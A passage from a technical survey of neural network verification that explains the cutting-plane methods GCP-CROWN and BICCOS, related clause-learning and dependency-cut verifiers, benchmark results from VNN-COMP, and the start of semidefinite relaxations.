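Even small networks can be hard to verify. Liao and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network with only 500 ReLUs, trained without any regularisation for verification. A full mixed-integer encoding verified 40% of the images, taking an average of 6,100 seconds each. α,β-CROWN also verified 40% with a 2,000-second limit, only seven percentage points more than with a 10-second limit. Based on attacks, up to 90% of the images might be verifiable. On a network of the same size with the same perturbation, PRIMA had verified 510 of 1,000 images in 159 seconds each, using joint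 constraints and an exact encoding to tighten the bounds in just one layer.

Liao and colleagues extended partial encoding. Their method first runs α,β-CROWN briefly to settle the easy images, then computes tighter bounds neuron by neuron, using binary variables only for the few neurons that most affect each bound. On six hard networks, it left 8–15% of images undecided and took between 46 and 420 seconds per image on average. α,β-CROWN with a 2,000-second limit left 20–58% undecided.

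## GCP-CROWN: cuts from an integer-programming solver

General solvers such as Gurobi, with which ERAN beat the specialised tools on small networks, add their own cuts as they search. Zhang and colleagues took such cuts from a solver and used them in a branch-and-bound search on a GPU. Their verifier, GCP-CROWN, extends beta-CROWN so that its backward pass accepts any linear constraint on the network, whichever layers it connects. MN-BaB could not have used these cuts because they include a variable missing from its relaxation.

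### The on/off variable

The mixed-integer program describes an unstable neuron with input $z$, output $y$ and limits $l$ and $u$ by

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-\delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $\delta = 1$, the fourth condition becomes $y \le z$, so $y = z$ and the neuron is active. If $\delta = 0$, the third condition forces $y$ to be 0. Earlier bound-propagation methods start from the triangle relaxation, which no longer contains $\delta$. GCP-CROWN keeps $\delta$ and lets it take any value between 0 and 1.

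A small example, which does not come from a paper, illustrates what $\delta$ is good for. Take two inputs between −1 and 1 and two neurons with

$$z_1 = 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3, \qquad z_2 = 2x_1 - 2x_2 - 3,$$

and let the output be $f = 1.2 - y_1 - y_2$. Both neurons have limits −7 and 1. They can never be active together, because $z_1 + z_2 = 4x_1 - 6$ is at most −2. The true minimum of $f$ is therefore 0.2. The triangles allow $y_1 + y_2$ to reach 1.5, so their lower bound is −0.3.

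Splitting the first neuron proves the property when that neuron is inactive. When it is active, the lower bound is still −0.3 if the verifier keeps the second neuron's old limits. Another split completes the proof, for a total of five subproblems. With the cut $\delta_1 + \delta_2 \le 1$, the verifier needs only one subproblem. Since $y_1 \le \delta_1$ and $y_2 \le \delta_2$ here, the cut limits $y_1 + y_2$ to at most 1, which raises the lower bound to 0.2.

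An integer-programming solver can find this cut by rounding. The conditions $y \ge 0$ and $y \le z + 7(1 - \delta)$ together give $\delta \le 1 + z/7$. Adding the two neurons' versions gives

$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 \;\le\; 2 + \frac{4x_1 - 6}{7} \;\le\; \frac{12}{7} \approx 1.71.$$

The left side is a whole number in every valid solution, so it can be at most 1. Gomory cuts, which are standard in general-purpose solvers, also combine existing constraints and then round. The method requires the integer variables but no knowledge of neural networks.

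### Any layer, any variable

GCP-CROWN accepts cuts of the form

$$\sum_{i} \left( H^{(i)} z^{(i)} + G^{(i)} y^{(i)} + R^{(i)} \delta^{(i)} \right) \;\le\; d,$$

where $i$ runs over the hidden layers and each row of the matrices is one cut. A cut can also include the network's inputs, which simply adds a term to the linear expression at the end of the backward pass.

The constraints of the other verifiers are special cases:

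- A split to $z_j \ge 0$ in beta-CROWN is the row $-z_j \le 0$. Its multiplier is the $\beta$ of that neuron.
- MN-BaB's constraints $Py + Qz \le p$ have non-zero entries in $G$ and $H$ for a single layer, and none in $R$.
- Each Active Set constraint connects one neuron's $y$ and $\delta$ to the outputs of the previous layer.

In the small example, MN-BaB could do equally well with $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$ because the two neurons are in the same layer. It has no equivalent constraint for neurons in different layers.

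The general form also avoids the universal convex barrier of Mao and colleagues, which applies to constraints derived from a limited group of consecutive layers. In their counterexample to $\mathcal{P}_1$, the output is the sum of four ReLU outputs and is never below 1, so requiring that sum to be at least 1 is a valid cut, and adding it gives the exact bound. However, deriving that cut already requires solving the verification problem. General cuts remove the theoretical limit on tightness, but a verifier still has to find good ones in a reasonable time.

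### Carrying a cut through the backward pass

Like MN-BaB, the verifier adds each cut to the expression it is bounding, with its own multiplier $\gamma \ge 0$. The expression now also contains $\delta$, so the backward pass has to remove $\delta$ as well as $y$.

Suppose an unstable neuron has weight $a$ on its output $y$ and weight $r$ on its on/off variable $\delta$ after the verifier adds the cuts. The verifier must replace $ay + r\delta$ with a function of $z$ alone. If $a \ge 0$, it uses $y \ge \alpha z$ as before, and $r\delta$ is at least $\min(r, 0)$.

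If $a$ is negative, the verifier needs an upper limit on $y$, and the encoding offers two. It applies $y \le z - l(1-\delta)$ to a part $\pi$ of the weight $|a|$, and $y \le u\delta$ to the rest:

$$ay + r\delta \;\ge\; -\pi z + \pi l + \bigl(r - \pi l - (|a| - \pi)\,u\bigr)\,\delta.$$

The constant term is best when the bracket is zero, which makes $\delta$ disappear:

$$\pi = \frac{u\,|a| - r}{u - l}, \qquad ay + r\delta \;\ge\; -\pi z + \pi l.$$

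With $r = 0$ this is the upper side of the triangle. A cut on $\delta$ changes the slope of that line. If the formula gives a negative $\pi$, the verifier sets $\pi$ to 0 and the constant is 0. If it gives more than $|a|$, the verifier sets $\pi$ to $|a|$ and the constant is $r$. Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues combines these rules for all layers. The printed version has a plus sign before $r$, which does not follow from the proof. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem with the minus sign.

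In the small example both neurons have $a = -1$ and $r = \gamma$, so $\pi = (1 - \gamma)/8$. The bound is $-0.3 + 0.5\gamma$ for $\gamma$ up to 1 and $1.2 - \gamma$ for larger $\gamma$. Gradient ascent would move $\gamma$ from 0 towards 1, where the bound is 0.2.

When the intermediate bounds are fixed, beta-CROWN's best bound equals the linear program's optimum, but GCP-CROWN's may be looser. This is because the formula for $\pi$ gives the best constant at one neuron without accounting for the effect of the slope on earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues note that a verifier could remove this gap by optimising $\pi$ as well. They ran only 20 steps of gradient ascent in their experiments, so they would rarely have reached the optimum anyway.

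### One set of cuts for the whole tree

A cut derived for the original problem holds for every input in the region, so it also holds in each subproblem, which contains a subset of those inputs. The verifier can therefore generate cuts once, at the root, and use the same matrices throughout the search. Only the multipliers need to differ between subproblems. However, a cut that relies on a split may fail on the other side of that split.

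The same cut can also become more useful deeper in the branch-and-bound tree. In the active half of the small example, $\delta_1$ is 1 and the cut reduces to $\delta_2 \le 0$, so the second neuron must be inactive. The bound in that half is then 0.2, and the second split is unnecessary.

When the verifier uses root cuts after a split has made a neuron active, that neuron's $\delta$ is the constant 1, so its weight $r$ must enter the bound as a constant. If the verifier left out a negative $r$, the bound would be too high and the proof could be wrong. Zhou and colleagues point out that the original theorem does not cover $\delta$ variables fixed by splits, and they extend it so that each active split contributes $r$ and each inactive split contributes 0. The verifier could instead rewrite the cuts to match each subproblem's splits, but this would take much longer, and the subproblems could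 no longer share one set.

### A solver on the CPU, a search on the GPU

Integer-programming solvers are slow compared with bound propagation, so GCP-CROWN runs its solver in parallel with the branch-and-bound search. The verifier sends the mixed-integer program for the original problem to the solver on the CPU and starts the search on the GPU at the same time. The solver has branching turned off, so it produces root cuts instead of running its own search. When cuts arrive, the verifier uses them in bounding the remaining subproblems.

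Until the solver returns cuts, the search is much like beta-CROWN's. A property that needs only a few splits may be finished by then, in which case the joint constraints cause almost no delay. Active Set tries to avoid delaying easy properties by estimating when a tight bound is worth computing. GCP-CROWN needs no estimate, because only properties that take a while are still unresolved when the cuts arrive.

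The search order matters for the same reason. Many verifiers start with the subproblem that has the lowest bound. GCP-CROWN starts with the easier ones, whose bounds are closest to zero, and leaves the hard ones until it has cuts for them. If the property is true, this delay doesn't lengthen the search. Zhou and colleagues observe that the order of subproblems doesn't affect the total running time of an ordinary search, because the subproblems share no information.

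In the model of running time, generating the cuts adds nothing to the time per subproblem if the CPU would otherwise be idle. It does require a decent CPU, and Zhang and colleagues used a desktop computer with 16 cores and one consumer graphics card. They generated the cuts with IBM's CPLEX because Gurobi, which usually solves verification problems faster, cannot export its cuts.

GCP-CROWN could still process large batches with the cuts added. It bounded 1,024 subproblems at a time on the oval networks and 2,048 on two residual networks, compared with at most 300 for Active Set on the oval networks and 100 for MN-BaB on ResNet6-A. Differences in memory and in how each tool computes intermediate bounds explain some of this gap. Still, the cuts seem to have reduced parallelism only slightly in GCP-CROWN, unlike the joint constraints in the other two verifiers.

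### oval20: time against subproblems

The oval20 benchmark consists of the 300 properties on the Base, Wide and Deep networks that De Palma and colleagues used for Active Set, with a time limit of one hour per property. Wang and colleagues collected the results of earlier verifiers when they introduced beta-CROWN. Each cell gives the average time in seconds, the average number of subproblems and the number of timeouts out of 100.

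| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 / 1,021 / 36 | 2,871 / 813 / 49 | 2,751 / 401 / 39 |
| Active Set, BaBSR | 382 / 12,005 / 7 | 166 / 2,233 / 3 | 190 / 2,492 / 2 |
| Lagrangian decomposition, FSB | 309 / 38,239 / 7 | 166 / 11,214 / 4 | 10.5 / 368 / 0 |
| beta-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 / 509,609 / 6 | 118 / 217,691 / 3 | 6.1 / 205 / 0 |
| beta-CROWN, FSB | 118 / 208,018 / 3 | 78 / 116,913 / 2 | 5.7 / 41 / 0 |

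On Base, GCP-CROWN averaged 4.1 seconds and 2,581 subproblems. Beta-CROWN with FSB took 29 times as long and needed 81 times as many subproblems. A single timeout would have added 36 seconds to GCP-CROWN's average, so it had none.

These figures come from different papers, and so from different computers and software versions. The Active Set row predates De Palma and colleagues' journal article, so it differs slightly from the numbers given earlier for that verifier.

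Dividing time by subproblems gives a rough time per bound, which on Base is 0.6 milliseconds for beta-CROWN, 1.6 for GCP-CROWN and 32 for Active Set. GCP-CROWN took about 2.8 times as long per bound as beta-CROWN, but its tree was smaller by a much larger factor. The true ratio of times per bound may be lower, because GCP-CROWN's total includes fixed startup time spread over far fewer subproblems. Active Set also had a smaller tree than beta-CROWN, with 17 times fewer subproblems, but each one took 56 times as long.

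The contrast is sharper on Wide. Active Set needed about fifty times fewer subproblems than beta-CROWN with FSB but took twice as long. Part of the difference is due to the branching rule. With BaBSR in both, Active Set needed 97 times fewer subproblems and took 1.4 times as long. Timeouts shrink the ratio of running times in this second comparison. Both verifiers timed out on three properties. If those runs lasted the full hour, they account for 108 seconds of each average, and on the other 97 properties beta-CROWN averaged about 11 seconds and Active Set about 60.

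On Base, the timeouts instead exaggerate GCP-CROWN's lead. Three timeouts account for 108 seconds of beta-CROWN's 118-second average. On the 97 properties that beta-CROWN finished, it averaged about 10.5 seconds and GCP-CROWN averaged at most 4.2. The cuts therefore made the verifier at least two and a half times as fast on these properties, which is much less than the overall factor of 29. They also settled three properties that beta-CROWN could not finish in an hour, which is probably the more important result for most users.

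The Deep network is easy for both GCP-CROWN and beta-CROWN with FSB. GCP-CROWN used more subproblems on it but still took less time. The cuts are unlikely to explain this, since a tighter relaxation has no obvious way to save time when the tree is larger. An average of 41 subproblems would fit in a single batch, so running times on this network depend mostly on fixed overhead, hardware and implementation.

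### oval21 and the 2021 competition

Two more benchmarks come from the 2021 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) describe how the teams built them and report the official results in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*.

The oval21 benchmark uses the Base, Wide and Deep networks again, with ten new images for each. A property now covers all nine wrong classes instead of one, and the time limit is 12 minutes. The OVAL team used two searches to choose the size of each input region. One found the largest region in which an attack failed to change the class, and the other found the smallest region in which single-neuron bounds failed to prove that the class could not change. The team then set the size two thirds of the way from the smaller result to the larger, so almost every property needs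 either splitting or a tighter relaxation.

The cifar10-resnet benchmark is less selective. It has 48 images for a residual network with 6,244 ReLUs and 24 for one with 14,436, with a time limit of five minutes. All of the images had survived an attack. Bak and colleagues report that 55% of test images survive the attack on the smaller network and 70% on the larger, while plain CROWN without splitting verifies 27% and 23% of test images, respectively. A single loose bound should therefore verify roughly half of the benchmark's images on the smaller network and a third on the larger.

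The table gives the number of properties proved in the competition.

| Tool | Main method | oval21 (of 30) | cifar10-resnet (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | beta-CROWN with splitting | 12 | 58 |
| OVAL | beta-CROWN, switching to Active Set | 12 | – |
| VeriNet | linear programs with splitting | 11 | 48 |
| ERAN | PRIMA constraints, partial mixed-integer encoding | 6 | 43 |
| Marabou | mixed-integer solver alongside its own search | 4 | 39 |
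| nnenum | splitting on a CPU | 2 | – |

A dash means the tool did not enter. Another tool, NNV, reported 16 proofs on oval21, but penalties for wrong answers made its score negative.

The joint constraints available in 2021 gave no clear advantage on either benchmark. OVAL, which could switch to Active Set on hard properties, proved as many properties on oval21 as α,β-CROWN and was usually faster. ERAN, which used PRIMA's constraints, proved half as many. Its team explained that ERAN needs both a strong GPU and a strong CPU, and that on the competition's machines one slowed down the other.

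Zhang and colleagues' results on oval21 look very different. Their table lists 23 properties proved by GCP-CROWN (their text gives 22), 11 by α,β-CROWN and 10 by MN-BaB. The official results differ slightly from the table, with 12 for α,β-CROWN and 4 instead of 5 for Marabou. Several tools found counterexamples, so at least two of the 30 properties are false and at most 28 were provable.

One row helps separate the effect of the cuts from that of the search. Zhang and colleagues also gave Gurobi the full mixed-integer program, with tight intermediate bounds from optimised bound propagation, and it proved 15 using its own branch-and-bound. Gurobi generates strong cuts too, but its splitting is slow because it bounds subproblems with linear programs on a CPU. Fast splitting without cuts proved 11 or 12, while GCP-CROWN combined fast splitting with cuts and proved at least 22. The comparison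 is imperfect because CPLEX and Gurobi produce different cuts and α,β-CROWN's result comes from the competition's hardware.

There was less to gain on cifar10-resnet, where α,β-CROWN had already proved 58 of the 72 properties with single-neuron bounds, leaving at most 14 more to prove.

### What the solver's cuts contain

Zhang and colleagues examined CPLEX's cuts on oval21 to find out what the solver had contributed. They treated each wrong class as a separate property, which gave 270 properties. Optimised bound propagation proved most of these without splitting, leaving 39 hard ones.

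CPLEX produced between 318 and 4,162 cuts for each hard property, with an average of 1,683. Before any splits, the average lower bound on these properties was −2.54. The cuts raised it by 0.51 on average, with improvements ranging from 0.04 to 1.54. The cuts alone proved four of the 39 properties.

The cuts covered only about a fifth of the distance to zero on average, and splitting had to cover the rest. But if a split on such a property gains 0.1, a gain of 0.51 makes the tree about 34 times smaller, by De Palma and colleagues' estimate of tree size. The cuts also stay in every subproblem, where they may help more than at the root, as in the small example.

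Of the 65,647 cuts in total:

- all contain at least one on/off variable
- 65,301 (99.5%) connect variables in more than one layer
- 65,197 (99.3%) contain at least one network input
- 51,617 (79%) contain a neuron's output
- 23,600 (36%) contain a neuron's input.

MN-BaB's backward pass has no on/off variables, so it could not have handled any of these cuts in this form. Zhang and colleagues conclude that constraints within one layer, the kind PRIMA generates, are not optimal in general.

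The counts are limited evidence for this because they show which cuts CPLEX produced, not which ones tightened the bound. A general solver builds many of its cuts by combining constraints from across the program, so its cuts will tend to span several layers whether or not that makes them stronger. A direct test would remove the single-layer or the multi-layer cuts and measure the bound again. The oval21 results favour GCP-CROWN's cuts over MN-BaB's constraints, but the verifiers also differ in batch size, branching rule and implementation.

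### The same search with and without cuts

Zhou and colleagues later reran beta-CROWN and GCP-CROWN with the same branch-and-bound code and the same branching rule, FSB. On the sample of 30 oval21 properties from the 2022 competition, beta-CROWN proved 20 and GCP-CROWN proved 25. MN-BaB had proved 19 of the 30 in the competition, on different hardware.

Cuts therefore increased the number of proofs by a quarter, whereas in the earlier figures they appeared to double it. Some of the change may be chance, because the two samples contain different images. The single-neuron search probably also did better this time because it ran on newer code and hardware, which left fewer properties for the cuts to settle.

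GCP-CROWN took longer on average, 32 seconds compared with 23. Zhou and colleagues attribute a similar increase for their own verifier to the additional properties it proves, which tend to take longer than the rest. In the same study, GCP-CROWN also proved more images than beta-CROWN on six of seven other image networks. These networks are all fairly small, and on much larger ones the solver may not return any cuts before time runs out.

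## BICCOS: cuts learned from finished subproblems

Zhou and colleagues found that CPLEX, the solver GCP-CROWN uses to find cuts, could not solve even the initial linear program within 200 seconds on image classifiers with up to about 30 million parameters, so it never started generating cuts. Their verifier, BICCOS (Branch-and-bound Inferred Cuts with COnstraint Strengthening), derives its cuts from subproblems that the search has already proved, so it does not need a solver. Active Set, MN-BaB and GCP-CROWN have to divide their time between tightening bounds and splitting, but BICCOS also uses its splits to obtain constraints that tighten later bounds.

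### From a proved subproblem to a cut

An ordinary search discards a subproblem as soon as its bound is positive and keeps nothing from it. Suppose the search splits neuron 1 and then neuron 3, and proves the property for the case where both are inactive. If a counterexample exists, it must make at least one of the two neurons active. In terms of the on/off variables, this is the cut

$$\delta_1 + \delta_3 \ge 1.$$

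For the general case, let $A$ be the set of neurons that the splits made active in the proved subproblem, and $I$ the set that they made inactive. The cut is

$$\sum_{i \in A} \delta_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in I} \delta_i \;\le\; |A| - 1.$$

The left side equals $|A|$ only if every neuron in $A$ is active and every neuron in $I$ is inactive, which is the combination that needs no further search. Every other combination gives at most $|A| - 1$. In the example, $A$ is empty, so the formula becomes $-\delta_1 - \delta_3 \le -1$.

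Unlike the earlier cuts, these can exclude real inputs. Some inputs may well make neurons 1 and 3 inactive together, and the cut excludes them. This is safe because the verifier has already proved that the output is positive for all of them. The new bound is therefore a lower bound on $f$ only over the part of the region where a counterexample could still exist.

The small network used to explain GCP-CROWN's cuts has two neurons that can never be active together. Splitting both produces a subproblem with a positive bound in which both are active. The formula then gives $\delta_1 + \delta_2 \le 1$, the same cut that an integer-programming solver finds by rounding.

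### Why the raw cut has no effect in its own tree

In that example the cut comes too late, because the search has only one other subproblem left. Even in a larger tree, the cut cannot tighten the bound for any other open subproblem in that tree. The open subproblem's path from the root separates from the proved subproblem's path at some split, where one path makes the neuron active and the other makes it inactive. The cut contains that neuron's variable, which has the opposite value in the open subproblem, so the inequality holds whatever the other variables are.

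Suppose the two neurons belong to a larger network, and the verifier first splits a neuron 0 that has little effect on the output. Each half then needs the same five subproblems as before, which makes 11 in total, counting the original problem. In the half where neuron 0 is active, the verifier proves the case with all three neurons active and obtains the cut $\delta_0 + \delta_1 + \delta_2 \le 2$. In the other half $\delta_0$ is 0, so the cut only requires $\delta_1 + \delta_2 \le 2$, which is always true.

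But neuron 0 was irrelevant to the proof. If the verifier leaves it out, the cut becomes $\delta_1 + \delta_2 \le 1$, which proves the second half without further splits. A search that finishes the first half before starting the second then needs 7 subproblems instead of 11.

### Dropping splits and proving the case again

After proving a subproblem, the verifier removes some of its splits and recomputes the bound with the rest. Zhou and colleagues call this step constraint strengthening. If the bound is still positive, the shorter list of splits gives a valid cut.

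The verifier chooses which splits to remove using their multipliers and the bound gains recorded during the search, both of which it has already computed. It keeps every split with a positive multiplier, since the bound depends on that split's sign condition. It ranks the others by how much the bound rose when the search made the split, and removes those with the smallest gains. The verifier then has to compute the new bound, because even a split with a zero multiplier replaced the neuron's triangle with an exact line, and the old bound may depend on that.

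Shorter cuts are stronger in two ways. They exclude more combinations of neuron states. A cut from ten splits excludes one in 1,024 of the possible combinations, while a cut from five of those splits excludes one in 32. They also tighten the relaxation more, where the variables can take fractional values. Each variable's agreement with the proved case can be scored from 0 for the opposite state to 1 for the same state. A cut with $k$ neurons requires the average agreement to be at most $1 - 1/k$, which is 0.9 for ten neurons and 0.5 for two.

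The verifier also merges cuts where it can. For example, adding $\delta_1 + \delta_2 \le 1$ and $\delta_1 - \delta_2 \le 0$ gives $2\delta_1 \le 1$. Since $\delta_1$ is an integer, this implies $\delta_1 \le 0$, which fixes neuron 1 as inactive for the rest of the search.

Each strengthening attempt takes one more bound computation. About half of the subproblems in a finished binary tree are leaves, so one attempt per leaf would increase the number of bound computations by about half. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues made one attempt per proved subproblem, with a removal threshold of 50%, and only during the first 40 rounds of the search.

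### Several shallow trees, then one broad tree

A raw cut can still be useful in a different tree. If a second tree splits neuron 3 first, the cut $\delta_1 + \delta_3 \ge 1$ forces neuron 1 to be active in the half where neuron 3 is inactive, so the search does not have to split neuron 1 there. BICCOS therefore starts with a short phase called multi-tree search, in which it grows several trees with different splits and shares the cuts among them. A cut from one tree may prove a subproblem in another, which gives a new cut.

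This phase lasted five rounds in the experiments. In each round the verifier took the 50 subproblems with the best bounds and split them into 400 new ones, which is consistent with four alternative splits for each. It then kept the tree it had expanded most often, since that tree's bounds were probably closest to a proof, and dropped the other trees but not their cuts.

The main search is breadth-first, so it handles subproblems near the root before deeper ones. A subproblem proved after three splits gives a cut with at most three neurons, while one proved after 20 splits may give a cut too long to be useful. Depth-first search would use memory slightly better, but the order matters here, unlike in beta-CROWN, because finished subproblems affect the remaining ones.

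### Clause learning in SAT solvers

SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula with yes-or-no variables can be true, have long learned from failed branches. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, conflict-driven clause learning, as a major reason these solvers can handle large problems. The clause "neuron 1 is active or neuron 3 is active" is equivalent to the inequality $\delta_1 + \delta_3 \ge 1$.

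A SAT solver can draw a conclusion from the clause only after it has made one of the two neurons inactive, but the linear cut can also help before either neuron is split. If the relaxed solution has $\delta_1 = \delta_3 = 0.3$, it violates the cut, and adding the cut may raise the bound. Zhou and colleagues give this and the use of bound propagation to shorten the cuts as the main advantages over clause learning.

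Several verifiers do learn clauses. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, combined clause learning with convex bounds in their verifier NeuralSAT. Isac and colleagues added clause learning to Marabou, and their tool, also called PICID, finds the responsible splits more directly. Marabou proves that a subproblem is impossible by finding a weighted sum of its constraints that gives a contradiction. In its encoding, a split only changes the limits on variables. PICID can therefore trace each limit in the sum back to the splits behind it and leave all other splits out of the clause, without removing splits on a guess and solving the subproblem again.

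On a set of handwritten-digit queries, PICID proved 209 and Marabou's proof-producing version proved 165. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the figures were 95 and 87. PICID also chooses its splits differently, so the clauses may not account for the whole gain. A verifier can also reuse clauses across queries, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) does when a new query is a refinement of an earlier one.

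### Dependency cuts in Venus

Venus, a verifier from Imperial College London, used cuts of almost the same form four years before BICCOS. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, looked for pairs of neurons in which the state of one determines the state of the other. In their example, a neuron receives $a - b$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 2 and $b$, the output of an unstable neuron, lies between 0 and 1. The input ranges from −1 to 2, so the receiving neuron is unstable. But if the neuron behind $b$ is inactive, $b$ is 0 and the receiving neuron must be active. So at least one of the two is active, which again gives a cut like $\delta_1 + \delta_3 \ge 1$. Each such dependency removes a quarter of all combinations of neuron states.

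Venus uses simple arithmetic on neurons' bounds to find dependencies between pairs of neurons in the same layer or in neighbouring layers. It does not use the property being verified, so its cuts exclude only combinations of neuron states that no input can produce. BICCOS can also exclude combinations that do occur but cannot violate the property, and its cuts can involve any number of neurons.

Venus repeats its analysis during the search because splits tighten the limits and reveal more dependencies. These dependencies may hold only under the splits made so far, so Botoeva and colleagues add those splits to the cut as extra terms. The cut is then always true in the rest of the tree and rules nothing out there, which is the same weakness as in a raw BICCOS cut. Venus has no step that removes the unnecessary terms.

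Botoeva and colleagues tested the parts of Venus on 100 images with a handwritten-digit network of 1,024 hidden neurons. Dependency cuts reduced the mean time from 38 to 26 seconds on the images that every version could solve. The convex-hull constraints of Anderson and colleagues reduced it only to 36 seconds, but they solved the two images that neither the plain encoding nor the dependency cuts solved. The solver slowed down when it computed dependencies too often, and it performed best when it computed them about once in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities.

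Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of cut by giving BICCOS cuts to an integer-programming solver and running it against Venus2, the later version of Venus. The solver with BICCOS cuts was faster than Venus2 on all four benchmarks, even though Venus2 also divides each problem into several easier programs. The comparison excludes the advantage of GPU bound propagation, but BICCOS first had to run its own branch-and-bound search to find the cuts.

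### Results on large and small networks

The main tests on large networks used 200 properties each from the cifar100 and tinyimagenet benchmarks of the 2024 competition. The table also includes the 30 oval21 properties from 2022. "Base" is BICCOS with strengthened cuts only, and "multi-tree" adds the initial phase with several trees. "Auto", the default, chooses multi-tree search, the solver's cuts or both based on problem size. Each cell gives the number of properties proved, the average time in seconds, and the average numbers of subproblems and cuts. The last two averages cover only properties that needed splitting.

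| Version | oval21 | cifar100 | tinyimagenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta-CROWN | 20 / 23.3 / 36,299 / 0 | 119 / 15.5 / 1,886 / 0 | 135 / 28.9 / 907 / 0 |
| GCP-CROWN | 25 / 32.1 / 13,182 / 5,635 | 119 / 19.3 / 1,884 / 0 | 134 / 31.6 / 809 / 0 |
| BICCOS base | 22 / 18.8 / 10,589 / 148 | 125 / 12.7 / 1,465 / 129 | 140 / 13.9 / 903 / 135 |
| BICCOS multi-tree | 21 / 17.2 / 7,378 / 135 | 123 / 12.2 / 892 / 148 | 140 / 17.8 / 897 / 169 |
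| BICCOS auto | 26 / 59.8 / 20,938 / 5,718 | 125 / 13.6 / 1,216 / 146 | 140 / 16.3 / 874 / 182 |

On the two large benchmarks, cifar100 and tinyimagenet, GCP-CROWN received no cuts, so it was equivalent to beta-CROWN with a few seconds of extra work. It proved one property fewer than beta-CROWN on tinyimagenet. BICCOS found well over a hundred cuts per property and proved six more properties than beta-CROWN on cifar100 and five more on tinyimagenet. At most 168 properties can be true on cifar100 and 157 on tinyimagenet, so BICCOS reduced the number of open cases from 49 to 43 and from 22 to 17, respectively. On a similar benchmark from 2022, BICCOS proved 72 properties, compared with 70 for beta-CROWN and 69 for GCP-CROWN. MN-BaB had proved 60 in that year's competition, on different hardware.

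The cuts reduced the average number of subproblems by 22% on cifar100 but by less than 1% on tinyimagenet. The average time on tinyimagenet still fell by half, which such a small reduction can't explain. The number of properties proved is therefore better evidence for the cuts than the average time is. One limitation is that cuts improve the final bound but not the intermediate bounds. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that cutting planes have no direct and efficient way to tighten intermediate bounds.

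On the small oval21 networks, the solver's cuts were clearly more useful for proving properties than BICCOS's own. GCP-CROWN, which uses the solver's cuts, proved five more properties than beta-CROWN, while BICCOS with only its own cuts proved two more than beta-CROWN. The auto version uses both kinds and proved 26 properties, one more than GCP-CROWN, but almost all of its 5,718 cuts must come from the solver. However, BICCOS's 148 cuts reduced the average number of subproblems at least as much as the solver's 5,635 did, although the averages cover different sets of properties.

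### What each part adds and how long it takes

Most of the gain on large networks comes from the strengthened cuts. Multi-tree search more than halved the number of subproblems on cifar100 relative to beta-CROWN, but it proved two fewer properties than the base version. Across the ablation's ten networks and benchmarks, it proved more than the base version on two, fewer on four and the same number on four. Zhou and colleagues write that multi-tree search significantly improves results and cite an increase to 54.5% verified accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network, but in their table that figure is for the auto version. Multi-tree search alone raised the accuracy from 52% to 52.5%, a difference of one image in 200.

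Average subproblem counts can also be misleading. On one of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, the base version averaged 26,609 subproblems and beta-CROWN averaged 1,566, but the base version also verified eight more of the 200 images. A few very hard images are enough to raise an average this much.

Multi-tree search took 2 to 10 seconds, and strengthening took 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard properties. Strengthening works on proved subproblems, so it takes little time when a few splits are enough. Multi-tree search runs before the main search, whereas GCP-CROWN's solver runs alongside it, so multi-tree search delays even properties that a few splits would have settled. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that under a short time limit the cuts may not have time to make up for the delay.

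### Making the cuts shorter still

BICCOS removes a group of splits at once and keeps the original list if the proof fails, so it can miss shorter cuts. Davis and Wu (2026) shorten the cuts more systematically in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*. Before the search, their method sets each unstable neuron to active and then to inactive, runs one quick bound computation for each case, and records which other neurons this forces into a single state. These implications form a graph, much like Venus's dependencies but based on tighter bounds.

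If a cut contains "neuron 1 active" and "neuron 5 inactive", and the graph shows that the first forces the second, the verifier can drop the split on neuron 5 without computing another bound. It then adds the remaining splits to an empty list one at a time, beginning with those that tightened the bounds most, and stops as soon as the list is enough for a proof. The splits on the list form the new cut.

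Davis and Wu added this to α,β-CROWN with BICCOS cuts. On 200 tinyimagenet properties, the number proved rose from 131 to 135, with about 5% more subproblems on average and slightly less time. On the largest of three CIFAR-10 networks, the number proved rose from 95 to 97. On that network, the average number of subproblems fell by 71%, but the time fell by only 10%, probably because a GPU handles many of the extra subproblems in the same batch. The initial computations took between 0.2% and 6% of the total time. The verifier also uses the graph to discard subproblems and to tighten the first bounds, so the shorter cuts are responsible for only part of the improvement.

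## Semidefinite relaxations with splitting

The relaxations covered so far all use linear constraints. A semidefinite relaxation also represents products of neuron values, so it can relate all the neurons of a layer to one another. Its bounds can be much tighter, but each one takes seconds or minutes to compute instead of milliseconds. A search has time for only a few, so each has to make a very large number of splits unnecessary.

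### Products of neurons in one matrix

A ReLU with input $z$ and output $y$ satisfies three conditions, which together describe it exactly:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y\,(y - z) = 0.$$

The third condition requires $y$ to be either 0 or $z$. The bounds $l \le x \le u$ on a network input can also take the quadratic form $x^2 \le (l+u)x - lu$. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives this formulation and the resulting relaxation.

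Let $v$ be the vector whose entries are 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs, in that order, and let $P = vv^\top$. Each entry of $P$ is the product of two entries of $v$, so the quadratic conditions become linear conditions on $P$. The remaining difficulty is that $P$ must have the form $vv^\top$. It does exactly when its top-left entry is 1, it is positive semidefinite (meaning $a^\top P a \ge 0$ for every vector $a$) and it has rank 1. The rank condition is not convex, and dropping it leaves a semidefinite program (SDP), whose minimum a solver can find reliably.

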